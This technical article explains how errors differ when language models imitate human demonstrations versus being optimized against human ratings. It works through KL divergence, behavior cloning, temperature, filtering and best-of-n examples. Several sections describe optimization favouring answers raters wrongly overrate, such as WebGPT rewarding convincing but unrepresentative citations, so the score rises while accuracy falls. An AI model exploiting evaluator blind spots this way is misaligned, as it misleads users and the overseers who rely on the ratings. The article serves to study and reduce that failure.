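# Imitating Human Judgments and Optimizing for Them: How the Errors Differ

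## How human judgments are used to train a model

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. The resulting model can continue a document but will not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. To turn it into an assistant, developers use human judgment in two ways. They can train the model to copy what people write, or they can ask people which outputs are better and then train the model, or pick among its outputs, to get high ratings. Most assistants now in use have gone through some form of both.

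Human mistakes have a different effect when a model copies people's answers than when a procedure searches for answers people like. Suppose one in every hundred answers a person writes contains an error the person doesn't notice, and the person prefers such answers to correct ones. A model that copies this person will give a wrong answer of this kind about one time in a hundred. A procedure that searches for the answer the person likes best may return a wrong one nearly every time.

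### Demonstrators, raters and reward models

A *demonstrator* is a person whose outputs a model learns to copy. A *rater* is a person whose scores, comparisons or approvals developers use to train a model or to select its outputs. One person can be both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model family whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers for about 33,000.

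A language model draws each answer from a probability distribution over possible answers, called its *policy*, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The *reference policy* is the model before any optimization, usually after some training by imitation. Developers measure later changes against it.

Raters cannot score every answer that a long training run produces. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of the score the rater would give. The usual raw material is comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For each pair in which the rater preferred answer A to answer B, training adjusts the reward model r so as to lower the loss

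−log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the preference the rater expressed. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing. A high score is therefore relative. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the answer a rater chooses is often incorrect and only better than the others shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

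### Cloning, selection and reinforcement learning

*Behavior cloning* trains a model by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability that the model assigns to what the demonstrator wrote. This requires no scoring. Filtering is a modest extension in which developers discard poorly rated outputs and train on the rest.

*Best-of-n* draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

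The reinforcement learning variant grew out of work on simulated agents. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used a human overseer's comparisons of short segments of an agent's behavior in place of the reward an environment would normally supply. The informal goal was to produce behavior the human prefers while asking the human as few questions as possible, and the formulation did not address whether the human prefers the right things.

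*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared all of these methods except filtering, using models trained to answer questions with the help of a text-based web browser. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used the demonstrations for behavior cloning and the comparisons to train a reward model, then optimized against the reward model with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, with n set to 4, 16 or 64. Raters preferred the answers of the largest best-of-64 model to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The team argued that imitation alone should not be expected to pass 50%, although a model that is less erratic than the people it imitates might. However, the raters followed the same procedure that had produced the reward model's training data, so any blind spot in that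 procedure would affect the test as well.

In the training recipes that Lambert surveys, other AI models now write many of the demonstrations and supply some of the ratings, and in mathematics and coding an automatic check often replaces the rater. Errors still occur, but they come from different sources. A test suite checks only some of the requirements in a program's specification, as Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

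### Production errors and scoring errors

A *production error* is a mistake in what a person or model writes or does. A *scoring error* is a mistake in judging an output, which makes its score differ from its true value. For example, a contractor who writes that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck makes a production error, and a contractor who marks that sentence as a good answer makes a scoring error.

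Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so the same person can be prone to errors when writing but notice them when judging. Lambert gives this difference in difficulty as a core reason why preference data works. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes the same point about qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where there is no single correct response to copy.

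How much comparisons add depends on the task. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained some models to imitate good examples and others to score good examples above bad ones, then tested how well each could tell better answers from worse. The scoring models did far better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, but about as well as the imitation models on tasks where an answer either passes or fails, such as writing code that must satisfy tests. The imitation models for code were a strong baseline because they had already seen a great deal of Python, and the experiment tested models' ability to judge rather than people's. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that ratings always carry more information than examples.

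Wahi counts as scoring errors both requirements that the evaluator leaves out and requirements that the evaluator tries to check but gets wrong. InstructGPT is an example of deliberate omission. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. WebGPT is an example of misjudgment. Its raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure rewarded a model for citing references the raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly.

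A scoring error does harm when it lifts a wrong answer above sound ones, making it an *overrated answer*. If a rater instead gives every answer the same undeserved bonus, the error is harmless because it changes neither the order of the answers nor the result of any selection among them.

The available figures measure how often raters agree, not how often they err. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the contractors erred independently, each would have been right about 84% of the time. Neither assumption is safe. Some disagreements are matters of taste, and counting them as errors makes the raters look worse than they are. Raters may also agree because they share a misconception, and the calculation then treats their mistake as a correct answer. The reward model adds its own errors. In a separate test,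 InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgments they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time.

The phrase "rare mistake" is therefore ambiguous. A production error is rare if it appears in few of the outputs, but a scoring error can only be called rare relative to a particular set of outputs. A rater may misjudge only one in a hundred of the reference policy's answers, but that rate depends on the policy as much as on the rater. If the policy changes, the same rater may face the kind of answer they misjudge far more often. Wahi describes how an error that is rare under the base model can become common once selection favors it, even if nothing in the system represents the evaluator's weakness.

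Production errors also differ in how they relate to training. Nakano and colleagues distinguish *imitative falsehoods*, which the training objective encourages, from falsehoods that arise because the model falls short of that objective. When a model repeats a common misconception from its training text, it is imitating that text successfully, so more data and a larger model would not fix the error. Better training might help when a model garbles a source while paraphrasing it, because the model has failed at its task.

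### Measuring departure from the reference policy

To compare methods by strength, one needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. The standard choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. In words: draw outcomes from p, note for each the logarithm of how much likelier it is under p than under q, and take the average. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

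Take a reference policy that gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, and a new policy that gives each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Nearly all of it comes from B, which the new policy has made fifty times as common. Exchange the two policies and the result is different:

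0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though practitioners often call it one. When p is a target and q is a model fitted to it, KL(p‖q) is the *forward KL* and KL(q‖p) is the *reverse KL*.

The divergence can depend heavily on the order in which the two policies are compared. If a new policy always gives answer B, which the reference gives 1% of the time, its divergence from the reference is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. In the other order, the divergence is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives an answer that the new policy never gives.

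In RLHF the divergence typically enters as a penalty. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL(policy‖reference policy),

where β sets the price of departure, so that a smaller β means stronger optimization. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit *overoptimization*, which is what happens when the score goes on rising after true quality has begun to fall.

### An example with three kinds of answer

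A small numerical example compares the methods on equal terms. The same person is both demonstrator and rater for a single factual question. The reference policy faithfully copies what this person writes, and its answers fall into three groups.

| Kind of answer | Share of the reference policy's answers | Rater's score | Production error? | Scoring error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | 0.8 | No | No |
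| Wrong, and the rater recognizes it | 10% | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Wrong, and the rater overrates it | 1% | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

The recognized errors are slips that the person makes when writing but would catch when reading, such as a wrong date. An overrated answer might state a false claim confidently and cite a reference that seems to support it. Both kinds of answer are wrong, so the reference policy's true error rate is 11%. Behavior cloning keeps that rate, while strong selection favors the 1% of answers that are overrated.

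The example is more favorable than reality in some respects. The rater always gives the same answer the same score, and the reward model reproduces those scores exactly. The rater also judges well, preferring the sound answer in 10 cases out of 11, or about 91% of the time, when shown a sound answer and a wrong one from the reference policy.

Ordinary checks would hardly reveal the flaw. The reference policy's average score is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.742. If the rater caught every error and gave every wrong answer 0.2, the average would be 0.734. A developer who inspected a random sample of a hundred answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no overrated ones. If one did appear, the flawed rater would give it the highest score in the sample, so the developer would need to check the facts another way to learn that it was wrong.

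## Behavior cloning and the mistakes it copies

The reference policy in the example gets 11% of its answers wrong because the person it copies gets 11% wrong. A short derivation shows why training by imitation reproduces the person's error rate.

### Why an ideal clone has the demonstrator's error rate

Let p(y) be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Developers collect N of the demonstrator's answers and adjust the model to maximize the average log-probability it assigns to them,

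(1/N) Σ ln q(yᵢ).

With enough answers, this average approaches Σ p(y) ln q(y), which splits into two parts:

Σ p(y) ln q(y) = Σ p(y) ln p(y) − KL(p‖q).

The first part depends only on the demonstrator, so training cannot change it. Maximizing the likelihood therefore minimizes the forward KL, which is zero only when q equals p. An ideal clone gives every answer, right or wrong, exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

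An answer is a sequence of words, and ln q(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of each word given the words before it. Training a model to predict the next word is therefore behavior cloning, one word at a time. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) derives the same result for a robot or vehicle that chooses an action in each situation. The probabilities of how the surroundings respond to an action are the same in both distributions, so they cancel, leaving only the demonstrator's and the learner's choices.

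This loss penalizes a model for making the demonstrator's mistakes less often than the demonstrator does. Suppose a model in the example gave the overrated answer 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and gave sound answers in the other 0.9% of cases. Users would be better off, but the forward KL would rise from zero to about 0.014 nats.

An ideal clone of several demonstrators reproduces the average of their distributions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a clone cannot outperform its best demonstrator, because its expected score is the mean of the demonstrators' expected scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question and that the model samples from the learned distribution unaltered (sampling at *temperature* 1).

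### Errors the demonstrator never made

Real clones have limited data and capacity, and forward KL affects what they get wrong. A model incurs a very large loss when it gives near-zero probability to something the demonstrator then writes, so training favors spreading some probability widely. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture. Most of its probability follows the true distribution of the next word, and a small remainder falls almost evenly across the whole vocabulary, including words no person would write there.

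If even 0.1% of the probability at each step goes to such words, a 500-word answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The text that follows may be worse than the stray word. Hewitt and colleagues illustrated this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. Without hedging, the model wrote text that was coherent over short stretches. When they mixed in a uniform distribution, a single stray word created a context that wasn't in the training data, and the text became a string of unrelated words.

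The usual remedy is truncation, in which the sampler discards the least probable words at each step. This removes many stray words, along with some that people do write. One common setting keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to 95%. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that setting left "Trump" as the only possible word after "Donald" at the start of a document.

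Forward KL can also lead a limited model to a point between two good options. In an example from Ke and colleagues, demonstrators avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. Suppose the model can represent only a single bell curve of fixed width over steering angles. Maximizing the likelihood centers the curve on the average demonstrated angle, which is straight ahead, so the clone often drives into the tree. Forward KL heavily penalizes leaving out either turn but doesn't explicitly penalize steering between them, whereas reverse KL would favor picking one side. A language model can represent both options because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next word.

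Other errors come from facts that follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a distribution can be expected to produce errors even when the training text contains none. They treat the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, minus two corrections. The corrections are small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

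No pattern in the text reveals a birthday that the model has not seen, for example, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then fail to match its training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with realistic data, which contains its own mistakes. A real clone sampled at temperature 1 will therefore probably have an error rate above the demonstrator's 11%.

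### How errors compound over a sequence

When a clone acts over many steps, its early mistakes affect the situations it encounters later. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator reached, so a driver who never leaves the road provides no examples of steering back onto it.

Ross and Bagnell analyzed the problem in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues give a simple version of the argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). Suppose the clone departs from the demonstrator with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers after its first departure. The first departure comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the clone loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most εH².

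With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the clone loses about 4.9 steps on average. If it recovered immediately from each error, it would lose only 0.1. Doubling the length to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, to about 18.8. ε measures how badly the clone fits the demonstrator, so a perfect imitator has ε = 0 and no imitation errors to compound, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a better algorithm alone cannot always avoid the quadratic growth. With |S| possible situations and N demonstrations, any learner loses at least on the order of |S|H²/N on some task. This holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do as it goes along, because it still knows nothing about situations it has not reached. Cloning matches this limit when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. The quadratic growth therefore comes from missing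 information, at least in the worst case. A learner that knows in advance how the surroundings respond to each action can reduce H² to H^1.5.

Later work found conditions under which sequence length does no harm. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss derived above, where the older analysis counted mismatched actions. For a deterministic demonstrator, the clone's expected shortfall is at most

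8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest total reward available over the whole sequence, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among, n is the number of demonstrations, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The sequence length H does not appear in the bound because the proof depends only on whether the clone and the demonstrator differ anywhere in a sequence, so a slip that leads to a hundred further errors counts only once.

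The result requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and that |Π| does not grow with H. The second condition is reasonable for a language model, which uses the same parameters at every step. The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues allows a different rule at each step, so the two results are compatible. If every step earns its own reward, R and the shortfall both grow with H. If the demonstrator also acts at random, as a person choosing words in effect does, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

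When a rater gives a whole answer one score between 0 and 1, R is 1 regardless of the answer's length, which is the favorable case. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with sequence length. Their simplified tests on language generation mostly showed the same result, though less clearly.

Errors compound again when the model cannot represent the demonstrator, as may happen when developers train a small model to copy a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases where the best available model is within a squared distance of ε² of the demonstrator, but training with the logarithmic loss selects a model whose squared distance is proportional to ε²H. They prove that any objective that adds up a loss word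 by word has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it in principle but requires too much computation to be practical.

Robots can do much worse because their actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple clone's error can grow exponentially with H, even when the physical system damps disturbances and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this.

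Committing to several actions at a time also helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that over H steps, a policy choosing one action at a time can multiply its training error by a factor on the order of 2^H, while a policy that commits to k actions can hold the factor to about (k+1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, committing to four actions at a time lowers the factor from about a million to about 3,000. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that error grows only linearly with H under a stability condition and with a suitably smooth learner. Text consists of discrete words, so the exponential results do not carry over to language models.

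### What low temperature removes

Developers can also change the learned distribution during sampling. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely answers more likely. As T approaches zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is called *greedy decoding*.

If each of the three kinds of answer in the numerical example is treated as a single answer, temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.7921 for the sound answer, 0.01 for the recognized error and 0.0001 for the overrated answer. Dividing by their sum, 0.8022, gives 98.7%, 1.25% and 0.01%. The total error rate falls from 11% to about 1.3%. The recognized error becomes eight times rarer, and the overrated answer eighty times rarer.

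This calculation doesn't use ratings, so the rater's high opinion of the overrated answer makes no difference. That answer's share shrinks the most because it is the rarest.

Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model outperforms every one of its demonstrators. They prove that a clone can achieve this at low enough temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most probable answer. A clone of a single expert who is usually right but sometimes picks an output at random meets this condition, because the random errors are spread over many outputs and the right one remains the most probable. The paper's formal definition of temperature exponentiates the probabilities instead of their logarithms. Under both definitions, the model selects the most probable answer as the temperature approaches zero, so the difference does not affect the result in that limit.

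To test the theory, the team trained language models of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess site, by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves, and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

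At temperature 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although one passage in the paper gives a rating nearer 1450 for the weaker model. They exceeded the maximum rating in their training data only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit came from a small share of positions. In games by the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. These results fit the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

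The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In their account, a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves did vary less in the 1500-capped data than in the other two datasets. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only three models and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur often enough to compare players' choices.

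Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of diversity more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert a copy, and corrupted part of each copy at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs written from these copies. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' own. Greedy decoding usually picked the right answer because about 20 experts agreed on it, while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones. This requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

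### When the mistake is the most common answer

Sharpening favors whatever the demonstrators say most often, so it amplifies a misconception that most of them share. If 60% of people give the same wrong answer to a question and the other 40% give the right one, an ideal clone at temperature 1 is wrong 60% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the error rate to 69%. With greedy decoding, the clone always gives the wrong answer.

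Lowering the temperature can make a mistake more frequent even when most answers are sound. The numerical example treated the sound answers as one answer, but people can word a correct answer in many ways. Suppose the sound answers take 89 different wordings, each with a probability of 1%, while the recognized error is always the same sentence, with a probability of 10%. That sentence is the most probable single output. Temperature 0.5 raises its probability to about 53%, and greedy decoding returns it every time. Language models apply temperature to one word at a time, so the exact figures would differ, but a mistake that is always worded the same way would still have an advantage over a correct answer with many wordings.

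| Wrong answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated answer; all sound answers worded alike | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Recognized error; all sound answers worded alike | 10% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Recognized error in one wording; sound answers in 89 wordings | 10% | 53% | 100% |
| Misconception shared by 60% of demonstrators | 60% | 69% | 100% |

Adding demonstrators with the same misconception does not help. According to Abreu and colleagues, a clone can still do well if people write more about subjects they know than about subjects they are mistaken about. For example, ten specialists might each write twenty correct sentences on a topic, while ninety other people each write one sentence repeating the same myth. Then 69% of the sentences are correct even though only 10% of the people are, so greedy decoding gives the correct answer. If everyone wrote one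 sentence, it would give the myth.

In simulations, Abreu and colleagues trained models to near-perfect accuracy on the writing of experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The proof that a clone sampled at temperature 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator does not apply here, because the demonstrators are not equally likely to have answered each question. For example, if lawyers write mostly about law and doctors mostly about medicine, a model trained on both can know more than any of them.

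### Estimating which demonstrators to copy

A developer who knew which demonstrators were reliable, and on what, could give their examples more weight. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to estimate reliability from the demonstrations themselves. They model each demonstrator as a mixture of good and bad behavior, in proportions that vary by person. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then use its predictions to infer how likely each action is to be good and how often each demonstrator acts well. They alternate between these two estimates until the estimates clearly separate the demonstrators. An expert then answers a few queries to identify which of the two kinds of behavior is good.

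On simulated control tasks, the method outperformed existing methods, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good. It performed comparably to methods trained only on the good demonstrations. Unlike some earlier approaches, it does not assume that bad actions are random, so it can handle systematic mistakes.

The method does need demonstrators of differing skill. If everyone makes a mistake equally often, knowing who produced an action doesn't help determine whether it is right, and with a single demonstrator, as in the numerical example, there is no one to compare. The method also goes beyond copying, because in its final stage an agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximize the inferred scores. Pan and colleagues caution that the agent may concentrate on a few highly scored actions without recovering the full range of good behavior.

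## Filtering and best-of-n selection

Ratings provide information that behavior cloning lacks about which of the demonstrator's answers are wrong. Filtering uses the ratings to approve or reject each answer separately, while best-of-n uses them to rank answers against one another. In the numerical example, about 1% of answers are wrong after filtering, compared with 63% under best-of-100.

### What a pass mark leaves behind

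Suppose a share w of all answers is wrong, and the rater approves a share f of the wrong answers and a share t of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

wf / (wf + (1 − w)t).

In the example, a pass mark of 0.5 admits every sound answer and every overrated one, and rejects every recognized error. Approved answers make up 90% of the total and overrated answers 1%, so the error rate after filtering is 0.01/0.90, or 1.1%. Filtering therefore removes all the errors the rater recognizes but slightly raises the share of overrated answers, from 1% to 1.1%.

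Rejecting some correct answers does little harm when there are others to choose from, but it does more when there is only one attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined an AI agent that repairs faults in real software, with a language model judging each repair. When the agent made a single attempt and the judge's pass mark was 0.5, filtering lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no others to replace them.

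With N attempts, the chance of returning a sound answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the share of answers the rater approves and a is the share that are both approved and sound. Extra attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change a/s, the proportion of passing answers that are sound. In the example that proportion is 98.9%, however many answers developers draw.

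Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a task's standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. Programs that passed the standard tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited retries.

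Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even without counting the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty was high enough. The ceiling is constant for any one task but differs between tasks. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

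A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to catch. In Iyengar's analysis, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passed, 11.9% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's.

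### Training on approved answers

The *filtered model* is the reference policy conditioned on approval. It never gives a rejected answer, and it gives each approved answer with its old probability divided by A, the total share approved. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that of all policies that give only approved answers, this one is closest to the reference policy. For any such policy q,

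KL(q‖reference) = KL(q‖filtered model) + ln(1/A).

The last term is the same for every q, so the minimum occurs when q is the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model diverges from the reference policy by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. If one approved answer was twice as common as another before filtering, it is still twice as common afterwards, whatever their scores.

Developers can train a new model to reproduce the filtered model's behavior by applying behavior cloning to the approved answers. In the example, an ideal clone would have an error rate of 1.1% and would not need a rater after training.

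*STaR* (2022) applied this idea to reasoning. A model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and developers keep the solutions that reach the correct final answer. For problems the model gets wrong, they show it the correct answer and have it write a justification. They train on both sets and repeat. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) notes, the method needs a known answer for each problem but no worked solutions.

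A filter that checks only the final answer will pass bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose half of a model's solutions contain faulty reasoning, and sound reasoning always gives the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, faulty reasoning is right about half the time, so a third of the approved solutions are faulty. If the answer is a number that faulty reasoning hits only 1% of the time, about 1% of the approved solutions are faulty. *STaR* lists questions with few possible answers as a limitation for this reason. Its method also needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance, and it did not work with GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

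### Whether a second round helps

After one round of filtering cuts the error rate from 11% to about 1%, a second round can cut it further if the rater doesn't repeat the same mistakes.

A less reliable rater might approve 90% of sound answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 11% of answers are wrong initially, the error rate after one round is 0.011/(0.011 + 0.801), or 1.35%. If the rater always gives a particular answer the same verdict, every answer that passed will pass again and the error rate will stay at 1.35%. If the mistakes are independent between rounds, as when a tired rater's attention lapses at random, a second round removes 90% of the remaining wrong answers and 10% of the remaining sound ones, which lowers the error rate to 0.15%.

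Real mistakes fall somewhere between these cases. Iyengar models them by giving each answer its own probability of approval. If every probability is 0 or 1, repeated checks change nothing. Otherwise, taking a majority vote over several checks makes passing answers less reliable if it raises the approval rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for sound ones.

Both outcomes occurred when eight language models served as judges. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, going from one judgment to a majority of nine raised the approval rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, and the overall success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking another judge mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA,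 which contains difficult science questions, nine judgments cut the approval rate for wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers to choose from, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

Repeated retraining can make the effect of a verifier's constant errors worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model that fits a line to data, generates new points around that line, keeps the points a verifier accepts, and refits. The verifier accepts points close enough to its own slightly wrong estimate of the line. Each refitted model scatters new points around its line, and the verifier rejects more of them on the side farther from its estimate, so the next fit moves toward that estimate. An exact copy of the filtered model would not shift in this way, because the verifier would accept everything it generated.

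The early rounds can still help, because a model fitted to a few real examples is noisy and filtering reduces the noise. In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, while retraining without filtering ruined them. In the long run, however, their theory predicts that the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including its error. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

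### How best-of-n reweights answers

Best-of-n has no pass mark. To see what it does to each answer, let U be the answer's *score quantile*, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. If no two answers have the same score and each is individually rare, a random answer's quantile is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below U only if all n do, which happens with probability U^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile,

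n·U^(n−1).

This density is the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability. With n = 10, an answer at the very top becomes ten times as likely, while a median answer becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. No answer can become more than n times as likely, even when scores tie, because an answer must be among the n draws to win, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability.

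Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the departure from the reference policy:

KL(best-of-n‖reference) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers state it as exact. It is close to the true value if scores don't tie and every answer's probability is far below 1/n². Long answers usually meet the condition on probability, since a model rarely writes the same one twice, but short answers may not. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound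 to models with continuous outputs, such as image generators.

Scores tie in the numerical example, so the quantile argument has to be applied to the three kinds of answer. Best-of-n returns a recognized error only if all n draws are recognized errors, which has probability 0.1^n. It returns an overrated answer if at least one draw is overrated, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| n | Recognized errors | Overrated answers | Total error | Average score from the rater |
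|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% | 0.742 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.808 |
| 12 | under 0.01% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0.823 |
| 64 | under 0.01% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0.895 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.927 |

The best choice is n = 2. Two draws are enough to remove most of the recognized errors, and each further draw mainly adds another chance of finding an overrated answer. From n = 12 onward, best-of-n is wrong more often than the clone. The average score rises with every increase in n in the table, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

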